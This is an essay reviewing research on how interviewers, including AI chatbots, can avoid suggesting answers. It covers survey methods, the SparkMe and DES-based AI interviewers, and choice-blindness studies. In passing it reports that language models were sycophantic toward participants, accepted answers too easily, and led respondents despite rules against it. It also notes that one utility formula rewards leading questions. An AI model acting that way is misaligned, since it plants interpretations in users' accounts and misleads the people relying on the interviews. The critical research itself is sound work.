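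Ground rules take so little effort that they are worth including, even though the evidence for them is weak and comes largely from children. Adults don't need the practice questions used with children, such as one about a dog's name. The chatbot can give people permission to object in one sentence, such as "If I get something wrong, please correct me", and repeat it when it sums up.

Context reinstatement suits a particular event that the user has already described, such as an argument at work last Tuesday. It could do harm if the chatbot suggested the event, because imagination exercises were among the factors that made false memories more common in the studies Scoboria and colleagues analysed. A change of perspective is riskier as a memory aid. Asking "What would your manager say happened?" may help someone think through an argument, but the answer is a guess about the manager and doesn't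 belong in a record of what the user saw.

Asking for everything is also less suitable outside an investigation. A witness accepts a long interview because the police need evidence, whereas someone chatting after a bad day may want advice or just someone to talk to. They may also not want a company to store every detail about their manager and their marriage. A chatbot can ask for a full account of one recent occasion and let the user decide whether to go further.

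Rapport may matter less on a screen than in person. *Interviewing in virtual environments* describes an experiment in which adult witnesses made more errors without rapport in face-to-face interviews, but the lack of rapport seemed to do little harm in a virtual environment. This is only one experiment, and a virtual environment isn't a text chat, but the result gives developers little reason to add small talk to improve accuracy.

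Silence is difficult to reproduce in text. A chatbot normally answers as soon as a message arrives, so a user who writes in short bursts may get a question before finishing a thought. Waiting a few seconds, or replying only "Go on", might have the same effect as the ten-second pause had on children, though the study of pauses involved spoken interviews and much younger people.

The biggest difference is that both protocols were designed for events with a clear beginning and end. "Start from the beginning" is a neutral request to someone who witnessed a robbery, but a user who has felt off for three months has to choose a beginning. If they have already mentioned a job change, that is the obvious choice, and they may tell a tidy story that starts on the first day of the new job even if the trouble had been building for a year. "Tell me about the last time you felt that way" is safer for a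 complaint like this because the user can describe one occasion without deciding when or why the feeling began.

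## Survey interviewing: fixed wording, neutral probes and AI follow-ups

Survey researchers need to compare answers across many people, so they want everyone to answer the same question. Police interviewers don't need to compare accounts this way, so they can let each witness decide where to begin. Survey researchers disagree about whether asking everyone the same question means using the same words or conveying the same meaning.

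### Same words or same meaning

Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, explain the dispute with an example. An interviewer for a US government survey asks whether someone had more than one job last week, and the person replies that they babysit for several families. It is unclear whether that counts as one job or several.

In strictly standardised interviewing, which Fowler and Mangione set out in 1990, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written and never explains it. If the respondent hesitates, the interviewer can use only neutral probes, follow-ups meant to add no content, such as rereading the question, repeating the answer options or saying "Whatever it means to you." The aim is to stop answers from depending on who the interviewer is.

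In conversational interviewing, which Suchman and Jordan advocated in the same period, the interviewer can explain the question in whatever words help. She would tell the babysitter that the survey counts this work as one job. Supporters argue that the same words mean different things to different people, so identical wording doesn't guarantee comparable answers. Identical wording doesn't prevent bias either, since a fixed list of answer options gives everyone the same hint about what is normal.

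### Floor lamps and end tables

*Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error* (Schober and Conrad, 1997) compared the two methods in a laboratory experiment conducted by telephone. Participants answered questions from government surveys about fictional situations rather than their own lives, so the researchers knew the right answers. Half of the situations were typical and half were atypical. For a question about buying furniture, a typical situation was a receipt for an end table, and an atypical one was a receipt for a floor lamp, which the survey's definition of furniture excludes.

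Nearly everyone answered correctly about the typical situations with either method. For the atypical ones, 28% of answers were correct in standardised interviews and 87% in conversational ones, but the conversational interviews took more than three times as long. Conrad and Schober's *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* also describes three compromises, such as giving a definition only when the person asks for one. Their accuracy fell between that of the two methods, and they took more than twice as long as standardised interviews.

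Atypical situations may be much rarer in real life than in an experiment where they make up half the cases. For their 2000 paper, Conrad and Schober therefore had professional interviewers ask 227 people about their own homes and purchases. Each person was asked the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. The first interview was always standardised. The second was standardised for about half the people and conversational for the rest.

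People changed 22% of their answers when the second interview was conversational, compared with 11% when it was standardised. When people listed what they had bought, 57% of the purchases fitted the official definitions in standardised interviews, compared with 95% in conversational ones. One woman first said that five people lived in her home, including a sister at college. She changed this to four when the second interviewer explained that students living away didn't count. The conversational interviews took 80% longer.

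Nobody checked answers against receipts in this study, and the conversational interviewers could mention items from the definitions as examples, which may have prompted some people to report purchases they hadn't made. But when people changed an answer about purchases in a conversational interview, they went from "yes" to "no" 59 times and from "no" to "yes" only 31 times. If the interviewers had mainly been suggesting purchases, most of the changes should have been from "no" to "yes".

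Fowler and Mangione worried that interviewers who explain questions would sometimes mislead people. Of the 121 questions that conversational interviewers explained in Conrad and Schober's transcribed interviews, they explained 116 correctly. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) reports that conversational interviewing improved answers in a national face-to-face survey without making them depend much more on the interviewer. But Conrad and Schober's interviewers had studied the official definitions for about an hour, and a chatbot without such definitions might make one up.

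A chatbot also can't count on users to ask what a question means. In the transcribed interviews, conversational interviewers clarified something 143 times, and people had asked for help in only 6 of those cases. Some may not have known that they had misunderstood, and others may have been embarrassed to ask about an everyday word.

Conrad and Schober argue that supposedly neutral probes aren't neutral. The probe "Whatever it means to you" implies that the person's own interpretation is the intended one, which is often false if the survey has an official definition. But it is true for the user who feels "off", because no agency has defined the word and the chatbot is trying to find out what the user means by it.

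A chatbot has to explain the terms it introduces. If it asks "How many bad nights have you had this month?", it can add, "I mean nights when you were awake for an hour or more." This clarifies the question without suggesting a number, unlike adding "Most people under stress have several."

### Finding the questions people misread

Survey researchers use cognitive pretesting to catch confusing questions before a survey begins. They might ask a few people to think aloud while answering, or ask them afterwards, "What did you take 'furniture' to mean?" or "How did you arrive at that number?" If several people misread the same phrase, the researchers rewrite it.

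The lists of purchases in Conrad and Schober's study reveal misreadings in much the same way, because they show what each "yes" covered. One question asked about moving expenses, meaning payments to professional movers. Of the 139 misunderstandings, 68 mostly involved people counting the cost of their own journey, such as petrol and lodging. Another 62 came from people who had moved themselves, for example in a rented truck. Adding "paid to professional movers" to the question would probably prevent most of these errors.

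The furniture question would be harder to fix. Its definition had 26 parts, and people's misunderstandings involved 23 of them, so a question covering them all would be too long to follow. The agencies had already pretested all ten questions in the study. Pretesting can catch common mistakes, but it can't prevent every misunderstanding that comes from one person's circumstances.

A developer can pretest a chatbot's fixed questions in the same way. After a test user answers "Have you been sleeping badly?", the developer can ask which nights they had in mind and what counted as bad. The developer can also ask "Did the question seem to expect a particular answer?" and "Did it mention anything you hadn't said?" Test users may notice a suggestion the developer missed, although people often don't realize they have been influenced.

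Questions that a model writes during a conversation can't be pretested individually, since each may appear only once. The developer can instead sample questions from trial conversations and ask the people who answered them what they thought each question meant. This tests the instructions that produce the questions, and the results may not hold for another model.

In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to develop instructions for a chatbot that would interview people in Germany about migration. When they tried the instructions with the newer GPT-5, the interviews lost focus and became far too long because the model asked so many probes. They went back to GPT-4o for the main study of 571 people. In another pretest, the voice version interrupted people who were still thinking, which the team might not have noticed from the wording of the questions.

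### How much an AI interviewer may improvise

Some AI interviewers stay close to the standardised method. The voice systems described in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* can read survey questions aloud word for word. If someone answers "Liberal" when the options are "Somewhat liberal" and "Very liberal", the system can ask which they mean. It can also explain a question on request, as a conversational interviewer would.

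AInterviewer, the platform Guven and colleagues used to interview students, gives the language model more freedom. Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026) explain in *AInterviewer* that researchers write the main questions and can have the platform ask them word for word. The model writes the probes, using the person's answers and any examples the researchers supply. At set points, the model also judges whether the person has already answered the next question, has refused to answer, or has had enough follow-ups.

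Researchers can also let the model reword a main question to fit what the person has already said. If they keep the wording fixed, the model can introduce a suggestion only through a probe, so reviewers know where to look for one. The platform can also test an interview on simulated respondents. This should help researchers find questions in the wrong order or poor responses to a disclosure of danger, but it is much weaker evidence of how people will misread a question.

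In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) let the model choose nearly all the questions. They gave GPT-4o an outline of the topic and a set of general rules, including "never suggest possible answers to a question, not even a broad theme". Sociology doctoral students graded 40 of its interviews at an average of 2.95 out of 5, where 3 meant an average human expert. In a second evaluation, its text interviews scored 3.2 and sociologists' text-chat interviews scored 2.8. With 16 interviews of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance. The grades were for overall quality, so they don't show whether the model followed the rule against suggesting answers.

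An outline can also work against such a rule. Before the French parliamentary election of 2024, Geiecke and Jaravel used the system to interview 442 people about how they would vote. Under the outline, the model had to find out whether people were mainly attracted by their party's ideas or were rejecting those of other parties. The model could hardly do this without bringing up rejection itself, unless the voter mentioned it first. Blocking other parties appeared as a reason in 73% of transcripts from the left and 71% from the centre, but 38% from the far right. All the groups had the same outline, so it alone can't explain the gap between them, but it may have raised all three figures.

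Human interviewers don't reliably follow rules against leading respondents either. In a small 2025 study, also called *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues gave GPT-4 and student interviewers the same guidelines. Coders found an average of 72 violations per interview in the five AI interviews and 64 in the six human ones. GPT-4 accounted for 67% of the cases of judging an answer, such as calling someone's definition of politics "quite insightful", and the students for 75% of the cases of suggesting one. Both led respondents despite instructions not to, but the sample is too small to show which did so more.

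### Four ways to follow up an answer

Probes differ in what they ask people to do. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds from the work of Oliver Robinson. Robinson criticises the older techniques of silence, which can make people uncomfortable, and encouragement, which can signal approval. The table shows how each of the four probes might follow up a remark that technology does a lot of good but can also be stressful.

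| Probe | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The details of an experience | "Can you describe in detail what you were doing when you felt stressed?" |
| Idiographic | One particular occasion | "Can you give me a recent example of when you experienced this?" |
| Clarifying | The meaning of the person's words | "Can you clarify what that means to you?" |
| Explanatory | A reason or cause | "Why do you believe that technology can be stressful?" |

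Sixty-four people each had three conversations about stress from technology with a GPT-4o chatbot that used one kind of probe throughout. They could end each conversation whenever they liked. The researchers rated how relevant, specific and clear the 1,287 answers were.

Answers to explanatory probes were less specific and less clear than answers to descriptive or idiographic probes, and less relevant than answers to idiographic or clarifying probes. When the chatbot asked how something came about, people sometimes just listed technologies that stressed them, perhaps because they had no explanation ready. The 16 people who got explanatory probes sent the most answers (404) and the 16 who got idiographic probes sent the fewest (228), so a developer who judged probes by the number of answers would have preferred the explanatory ones.

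This is another reason to start with a recent occasion when questioning the user who feels off. However, Jacobsen and colleagues did not test whether any of the probes suggested answers to people, and two of their examples could. The speaker says only that technology can be stressful, but the descriptive probe assumes that they have felt stressed, and the idiographic probe assumes that they have experienced "this". A chatbot can avoid the assumption by first asking, "Has that happened to you?" and, if it has, following with, "Tell me about the last time."

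### What SparkMe rewards

Some developers define a good interview mathematically and have a system search for questions that will produce one. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, do this for interviews in which the researcher has a list of topics but also hopes to learn something unexpected. Their measure of an interview's value, or utility, is

*U* = α*C* − β*L* + γ*E*

*C* is coverage, the sum of scores between 0 and 1 for how fully the answers address each planned subtopic. *L* is a penalty for the interview's length, and *E* is the sum of similar scores for relevant but unplanned themes. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each part counts.

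SparkMe uses this idea during the interview. One part of the system asks the questions and another keeps notes on what the person has covered. Every two turns, a third part, the planner, simulates several ways the conversation could continue, using a language model to make up the person's answers. It scores each simulated conversation and recommends the most promising direction to the part that asks the questions.

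Anugraha and colleagues define an unexpected theme as something the participant introduced. But the language model identifies these themes by whether they fit one of the main topics, fall outside the planned subtopics, and open up a new line of questioning, not by who mentioned them first. The formula also has no penalty for suggestion, so a theme that the interviewer suggested and the participant took up could count in full.

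The weights show how this could reward a leading question. When Anugraha and colleagues score interviews on their list of 48 subtopics, a fully explored new theme adds 1/24 and each question after the tenth subtracts 1/72. Past that point, a leading question that is certain to produce such a theme would gain 1/24 − 1/72, or 4/144. An open question with an even chance of producing one would gain an average of 1/48 − 1/72, or 1/144, a quarter as much.

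Anugraha and colleagues say that others could add terms to the formula for considerations such as rapport or ethics. A developer could subtract δ*S*, where *S* is the number of ideas the interviewer raised before the participant did. In this example, the open question would score higher only if δ were more than 1/48.

### A borrowed phrase

Anugraha and colleagues print part of an interview in which a language model plays a respondent who does legal research. The planner had simulated this person using AI to "stress-test my own assumptions". In the interview itself, SparkMe invited the respondent to think of AI as "a kind of 'stress test' for your own reasoning". The answer began, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning".

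SparkMe's question also assumed more than the planned one, which was whether the respondent ever deliberately used AI in ways that invited errors. SparkMe instead asked how they designed their use of AI to produce moments of insight, which assumes that they did so on purpose. A reader of the notes might conclude that the respondent had a deliberate method and had described it in their own words.

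This is one example, and a person might have rejected the phrase. The simulated respondent was told to answer every question and encouraged to add new insights, but it wasn't told to object to mistaken assumptions. Like DocCHA's simulated patients, it can't show how easily an interviewer would lead a human.

In a study of 70 workers, 35 talked to SparkMe and 35 to MimiTalk, a rival AI interviewer. On a five-point scale, people rated SparkMe higher for covering the topics (4.37 compared with 3.14) and adapting to their answers (4.09 compared with 3.49). The automatic procedure found no unexpected themes in the MimiTalk interviews. At least one of those 35 people probably raised something new, so the procedure may have missed themes that MimiTalk's notes didn't record well.

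### Checking SparkMe for leading questions

Anugraha and colleagues also used a language model to look for leading questions in the interviews with workers. They counted both suggestive wording and implicit judgements of what the person had said as leading. The model had the full transcript, so it could check who had introduced an idea. It scored each question on a five-point scale, and the researchers merged the top three categories because their criteria were so similar. On the resulting scale, 1 meant strongly leading, 2 mildly leading and 3 acceptable.

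SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973. Each leading question lowers the average by at least one point divided by the number of questions, so the model rated at most about 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's as leading. It gave the lowest score to only two questions from SparkMe and three from MimiTalk.

Those rates are reassuring, but they depend on how the model scored the questions. A question got the lowest score only if it was leading and the reply raised doubt about whether the answer was the person's own. If someone adopted a suggestion smoothly, their reply would raise no such doubt, so the question would count as mildly leading at most. One of the two SparkMe questions with the lowest score asked what challenges or benefits someone had noticed as they learned to write prompts. Anugraha and colleagues themselves consider that question only mildly leading. They compared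 their automatic coverage scores with human ratings but report no such comparison for individual leading questions.

Five human experts with doctorates and experience in qualitative or user research read 10 whole interviews from each system without knowing which system had conducted them. They rated how well the interviewer preserved participants' authorship by not imposing its own assumptions and framing. SparkMe scored 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20. The difference could be due to chance, but with so few transcripts, MimiTalk's true lead could also be as large as a full point.

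The experts rated SparkMe clearly higher than MimiTalk for building on people's answers (4.00 compared with 2.95) and for probing (3.85 compared with 2.70). Their written comments described MimiTalk's questions as generally shorter and more neutral, and SparkMe's as sometimes long, in several parts or heavily framed. SparkMe's closer follow-up may therefore have brought more interpretation into its questions.

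A planner that chose only the topic of the next question could still follow up on interesting remarks without adding an interpretation. In the legal interview, it might have chosen the respondent's earlier remark about AI errors, with the follow-up "Tell me about the last time that happened." If the respondent had then described testing their own reasoning, the idea would have been theirs. When counting unexpected themes, researchers could also include only those the respondent raised before the interviewer did.

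## Asking about feelings and thoughts that nothing outside can check

A transcript can show that the user mentioned dread before the chatbot did, but not whether "dread" was the right word. When Loftus's students reported seeing a barn, she could show they were wrong because the film they had watched didn't contain one. There is no comparable record of how the user feels in the mornings, so if a suggestion changed their account, no one could show that any detail was false.

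The user may not notice the chatbot's influence either. If the chatbot suggests "anxious", they may say "Yes, that's it" with equal conviction whether they recognised the feeling or just adopted the label.

### The reasons people give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when an interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

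According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who explain a decision are usually judging what would plausibly cause such a decision, using theories they share with those around them, rather than remembering how they decided. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the people may have asked themselves why anyone enjoys parties, then checked that no one they strongly disliked was there.

If people explain their judgments using shared ideas about what influences them, outsiders should be able to guess their explanations. Nisbett and a colleague had women read about a job applicant, varying five details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't read the application, guessed what effect such details would have. The women's explanations of how much they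 liked the applicant closely matched the outsiders' guesses (a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match) but not the actual effects (−0.31). For ratings of her intelligence, the women's explanations and the outsiders' guesses both closely matched the actual effects (0.94 and 0.98), which Nisbett and Wilson attributed to clear shared ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent. Each correlation compares only five details, so its exact size means little.

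A language model can probably make the same guesses as outsiders, because it has learned from text in which people explain themselves. If a chatbot suggests that a new job is spoiling the user's sleep and the user agrees, both may be drawing on the same popular theory, so their agreement is weak evidence about the cause. In an earlier study, people with insomnia tended to blame stress or anxiety and overlook more ordinary causes, such as an overheated room or smoking before bed.

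People can also fail to notice that their views have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which students wrote essays against their own opinions and then came to agree more with what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A user who comes to see themselves as anxious during a chat might likewise sincerely say they have always seen themselves that way.

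This evidence mostly concerns why people do things and how their attitudes change, so a chatbot has more reason to doubt an explanation such as "It's because of the job" than a report of a feeling such as "I dread mornings". Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some participants may have denied a cause to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that people might report their mental processes accurately if someone interrupted them at the right moment or coached them in introspection.

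### Swapped photographs and a longer interview

In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to test whether people notice when they are explaining a choice they didn't make. They showed 80 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes secretly the rejected one, and asked for the reasons for the choice. Participants noticed only 27.5% of the swaps. In the first version of the experiment, the team found no significant difference in certainty, specificity or emotion between explanations for real choices and those for swapped ones.

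The question "Why did you choose this one?" presupposes that the person chose the face on the card, much as Loftus's question presupposed a barn. Trust in the experimenter is unlikely to fully explain why participants accepted this, since Vogel reports in a Lund University thesis that people still miss false feedback about their choices when they have been told to look for it.

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested whether a different kind of interview would help. Thirty students each made 15 choices between faces, and the experimenter swapped three of the photographs. After two of the swaps, the student looked at the card and explained the choice as usual. After the remaining swap, the card stayed face down while an interviewer questioned the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

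This was an elicitation interview, now better known in English as a micro-phenomenological interview. The interviewer helps the person return to a particular moment by asking them to recall what they saw and heard, much as police interviewers do in context reinstatement. The interviewer then asks how the experience unfolded, with questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "What happens after this?" If the person starts explaining or generalising, the interviewer brings them back to the moment. The interviewer never asks "why", because it invites the kind of theories Nisbett and Wilson described.

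| When the student noticed the swap | After the usual question | After the long interview |
|---|---|---|
| On seeing the card again | 5 of 48 (10%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| At the end, naming the photograph at once | 4 of 48 (8%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| At the end, with weaker signs of having noticed | 7 of 48 (15%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Total | 16 of 48 (33%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

Elsewhere the paper counts 46 and 24 swaps instead of 48 and 25, but this hardly changes the percentages. More importantly, over half the students who noticed a swap after the long interview did so only at the end of the experiment, when the researchers asked whether anything had seemed odd and then revealed the trick. Even so, the interview roughly tripled the share who noticed as soon as they saw the card.

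The interviewer knew which cards had been swapped and could have given them away by tone or expression. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the interviewer hadn't suggested anything about the faces, but a transcript can't rule out a nonverbal hint. They decided against using an interviewer who didn't know about the swaps, partly to stay close to the original experiment.

The researchers attribute the higher detection rate to students' repeated recall of the photographs and the moment of choice. They conclude that students' descriptions of how they chose were also reliable, but this doesn't follow, because someone can remember a face well enough to notice that it has been swapped and still be wrong about why they preferred it. The researchers suggest a better check, which is to record eye movements and see whether someone who reports looking first at the left-hand face really did.

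Some students still missed the swap after a long interview. In the handful of these cases that the researchers could classify, students had chosen by the feeling a face gave them rather than by comparing features. Three of these students had nevertheless given detailed and consistent descriptions, which Petitmengin and colleagues take as a sign of authenticity. But the shopping-mall experiments showed that people can describe an invented event in detail, and consistency doesn't guarantee authenticity either.

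The interview also contained some suggestion. In a published transcript, the interviewer asks a student called Rodolphe where he now sees the photographs, how big they are and whether one of them is fuzzy or clear. These questions assume that he has a mental picture with a position and a size, though they add nothing about the faces. Rodolphe also says that he said something to himself about the second face. When the interviewer asks whether he said it in his head "or did something else happen", he decides that it was a reflex without words. The question may have helped him replace a figure of speech with an accurate description, or it may have led him to abandon a description that was already accurate.

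*On the possibility and reality of introspection* (2023), a defence by practitioners of the method, replies that the standard objections apply to an abstract image of introspection and not to what trained interviewers do. *What's in a BIP?* (2026), a study of moments when people's sense of being in a virtual world breaks down, notes that the interviews follow precise steps that require specialised training. But researchers still have to show that these steps produce accurate descriptions, and the evidence from the swapped photographs only partly does so.

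### The moment before a beep

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES), which uses the kind of interruption that Nisbett and Wilson thought might help. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random during everyday life, according to *Descriptive Experience Sampling*, an introduction to the method. They note whatever was in their experience at the last undisturbed moment before each beep. Within 24 hours of collecting about six such moments, they go through them in an interview.

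The interviewer's questions are all versions of "What, if anything, was in your experience at the moment of the beep?" Hurlburt calls this question "open-beginninged". "What were you feeling?" is open-ended, because the person can name any feeling, but it assumes there was one. The DES question also allows for a thought, an image, the taste of coffee or nothing at all. Interviewers ask only about that moment, not about what the person usually feels.

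Participants need practice to answer this way. In *Describing Inner Experience?*, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel (2007) interviewed a woman they call Melanie about what she was experiencing each time a beeper sounded. She began her first answer by explaining that a chair had arrived in a huge box and she had just unwrapped it. This was useful background, but it didn't describe her experience at the moment of the beep. DES participants are interviewed on several days and are supposed to get better at separating the moment from its background and from later explanations.

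The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, Hurlburt's sceptical co-author on the book, doubts that people describe even their current experience well. By the time of the interview, participants may have filled gaps in memory with assumptions about what minds are like, and they may also pick up on what the interviewer expects. Hurlburt agrees that people's general statements about their inner lives are often wrong, but argues that DES avoids the main sources of error by asking about single, recent moments and setting assumptions aside. He also notes that participants are often surprised by what they find.

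Such surprises are evidence that participants aren't just repeating their own theories, but the new idea could still have come from the interviewer. People interviewed with the same method give very different accounts, which supports Hurlburt's case. Some often report talking to themselves in their heads, while others report images or "unsymbolized thinking", a definite thought without words or pictures. An interviewer who imposed one view of the mind on everyone should produce less variety.

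The training is harder to defend. *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies* (Piccinini, 2010) defends DES as a public method, but describes an interviewer who corrects the participant's apparent mistakes. Correction is fairly safe if Melanie has included something that happened before the beep, but riskier if she says she was thinking in words and the interviewer doubts it. Over several days, participants might learn to describe their experience more accurately or might learn which descriptions the interviewer accepts, and their reports could look the same either way.

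A later dispute about reading shows how hard it is to tell whether people's reports reflect their experience or their assumptions and training. Schwitzgebel and a colleague asked people how often they heard an inner voice while reading, and the average answer was 4.6 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"). They also beeped each reader once, between 30 and 90 seconds into a text. In a commentary on the study, Hurlburt (2018) concentrates on inner speech because untrained and trained participants differ so sharply in how they report it. Untrained readers may report a voice because they assume that reading involves one, or trained participants may have learned to discount a voice that was really there, and no recording could show which explanation is right.

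### An AI interviewer built on DES

Because DES needs expert interviewers, studies rarely include more than ten people. In *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale*, Carmon, Bersch and colleagues (2026) describe an AI interviewer they developed with Hurlburt to make larger studies possible.

They first told a language model to read a collection of DES transcripts and interview people in Hurlburt's style. The model strayed from the moment of the beep, missed unclear descriptions and accepted answers too easily. It was also sycophantic towards participants, as language models tend to be. Reading the transcripts hadn't enabled it to judge, as the expert could, when an answer needed more work.

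The team therefore wrote out the judgements an interviewer should make before asking anything. The current version runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and goes through four stages after each message.

The first is message appraisal. The model classifies the message as a description of experience, small talk, or a question about the procedure. It assesses only descriptions, on eleven dimensions of quality. The first three concern the moment and the other eight the experience. The examples in the table are invented.

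| Dimension | What the model checks | A remark that needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge clarity | Is this about the precise moment of the beep? | "I'd been dreading the meeting all morning." |
| Before/after separation | Is later reflection kept apart from the experience? | "Looking back, I must have been worried." |
| Sequence clarity | Is the order of events clear? | "There was the email, and a knot in my stomach." |
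| Modality clarity | Was it words, an image, a feeling or something else? | "My manager was on my mind." |
| Interpretive unpacking | Do vague verbs have specific content? | "I was realising something." |
| Concrete detail | Are there exact words, visual features or places in the body? | "It was an unpleasant sensation." |
| Source clarity | Did the person experience this, or infer it? | "I was anxious, since I always am on Mondays." |
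| Coherence | Do the parts of the description fit together? | "My mind was blank and I was telling myself to hurry." |
| Metaphor specificity | What does a figure of speech stand for? | "My head was a washing machine." |
| Salience | What was central and what was in the background? | "Traffic, coffee, the meeting, it was all there." |
| Separability | Was this one experience or several at once? | "I was sad and heavy." |

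For each dimension, the model chooses from a short list of named categories, running from ideal to worst, each with a fixed score. A researcher can therefore see what problem the model identified in an answer. The model also rates the person's "experiential access", meaning how directly they seem to be in contact with the experience rather than just talking about it. However fluently or confidently the person says "I was thinking about my brother", it counts as low access until they have given concrete detail and at least roughly located the moment.

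This rule would stop a chatbot from treating a smooth answer as a good one. But concrete detail doesn't prove that people have access to what they're describing either. People explaining why they chose a photograph that had been swapped were about as specific as people explaining real choices. An interviewer that keeps asking for detail may also get details that weren't in the experience.

The second stage, experience modelling, partly guards against this. The model keeps a registry with three categories: directly in experience, uncertain, and not in experience. New information starts as uncertain and moves to "directly in experience" only when the interview has clearly established it. Suppose a participant says they were anxious when the beep sounded. The model would list the anxiety as uncertain until they had described what it was like at that moment, and would move it to "not in experience"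 if they turned out to have only inferred it from the day of the week.

In the next step, strategy selection, the model picks one to three weaknesses to work on. Early in a participant's training, it concentrates first on finding the moment, then asks what was in it. If several questions about the same weakness don't help, it has to try something else or end the topic. Without this limit, a participant might invent an answer to make the questions stop.

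In the last stage, query composition, the model writes one question in the participant's own language, without assuming what kind of experience it was. If access is low, it words the question tentatively and invites correction instead of agreement. Its instructions forbid confirming the participant's interpretations, offering generic praise or overriding an "I don't know". In DES, that answer is useful information about the limits of what the person can report. Most chatbots would probably respond to it with a list of possible feelings.

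The participant's wellbeing takes priority over all of this. If someone seems distressed during the interview, the model should pause, offer to stop and direct them to the human researchers. A report that they felt distressed at the moment of the beep isn't by itself a reason to pause. Between sessions, the system updates a profile of how well the person describes experience and which kinds of question it has used with them. The profile helps the model adapt, but a mistaken judgement that someone has poor access to their own experience could affect the next interview before that person has said anything.

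Carmon and colleagues tested the design by feeding it participants' answers from old transcripts and comparing its choice of strategy with the human interviewer's. They revised it until the early differences disappeared. Hurlburt reviewed the system's interviews, and the team tried it on simulated participants and on researchers. None of this shows how it performs with ordinary people. The participants in the old transcripts were answering a human expert, so the test couldn't show how they would have replied to the model. This matters because GPT-4, in trials of child interviewing, did much better on written excerpts than in conversation.

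The team calls validation against expert interviews the next step, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026. They acknowledge that the design reflects one practitioner's style. Even a close match with expert interviews would show only that the model follows DES faithfully, so Schwitzgebel's doubts about DES would apply to the model too.

The AI interviewer makes one of those doubts easier to test because it can interview people immediately after a beep, while human interviewers usually have to wait until later that day or the next. Researchers could randomly vary the delay and see whether people's descriptions change with it. If so, at least some of the descriptions would have to be wrong or incomplete.

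### Accounts that a conversation helps to make

The discussion so far has assumed that the person has an experience and the interviewer's job is to get an undistorted description of it. But the philosopher Osler (2025) argues in *Knowing oneself through and with AI* that the stories people tell about who they are often take shape in conversation and may not exist in finished form beforehand. Listeners influence these stories by asking about some parts and ignoring others, by reacting, and by offering interpretations.

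On this view, a chatbot that asks about a bad day at work helps create the user's account of it. If Claude tells Osler that she was brave to have an uncomfortable conversation, it offers a way of seeing the event that she might not have thought of. This can be valuable, particularly for someone lonely with nobody else to talk to. People rely on friends and relatives for this too, and a person who worked everything out alone wouldn't necessarily understand themselves better.

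Osler worries about two opposite ways this can go wrong with a chatbot. Users may give its interpretation too much authority, because it talks like a person but seems as impartial as an instrument. Or they may have too much control over the interpretation, because an agreeable chatbot will support whatever story they prefer. If Osler described herself as quiet, her sister would question it, but a chatbot with only Osler's account to go on would have no reason to.

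Some experimental evidence suggests that giving an account of something can change it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) followed the card trick with a second round of choices between the same faces. People became more likely to choose a face they had originally rejected if the experimenter had handed it to them as their choice. Their false explanations of why they liked it therefore became truer afterwards. The experiment tested mild preferences between strangers' faces, so it is only weak evidence about how people come to see themselves as anxious or brave.

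Conversation probably shapes some parts of a report more than others. Suppose the user writes, "I woke up with a tight chest. It's the job. I'm just an anxious person." The tightness was either there or not, even if only the user could tell. "It's the job" is a causal claim, a kind that Nisbett and Wilson found people often get wrong. "I'm just an anxious person" generalizes from many mornings, and a conversation could influence whether the user keeps seeing themselves that way.

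A question about the tight chest can be "non-suggestive" in the DES sense of not assuming that any particular experience was there. No question about what kind of person someone is can be neutral in this way, because asking at all encourages them to find an answer. A more realistic standard for those questions is that the account should depend mainly on the person, and as little as possible on what the interviewer expected to hear.

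Without knowing what anyone truly feels, researchers can test whether a chatbot's guesses affect what people report. They could randomly assign users with similar complaints to two chatbots, one that initially guesses burnout and another that guesses boredom. If 50% of the first group and 20% of the second then called themselves burnt out, the difference of 30 percentage points would come from the chatbots. If the groups didn't differ, the chatbots might still have influenced both through a shared assumption, such as that something must be wrong.

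It also matters whether the person can recognise and reject what the interviewer contributes. A friend who says "You sound more bored than worried to me" may change how someone sees their own situation, but this is clearly the friend's opinion and the person can disagree. A chatbot that writes "So you've been feeling bored", as if summarising what the user said, does something closer to the card trick, because it gives the user a description they never chose and asks them to explain it.

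## A questioning procedure for a chatbot and how to test it

A chatbot is less likely to give people a description they never chose if it keeps track of who said what. The procedure proposed below is based on that idea. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and most of its parts come from interviews with children, witnesses and research participants, so they may work differently in an ordinary chat.

1. Check every message for signs of danger. If there are any, leave the procedure and ask directly.
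2. Ask for a free account without naming a feeling or a cause.
3. Quote something the user has mentioned and ask about the last time it happened.
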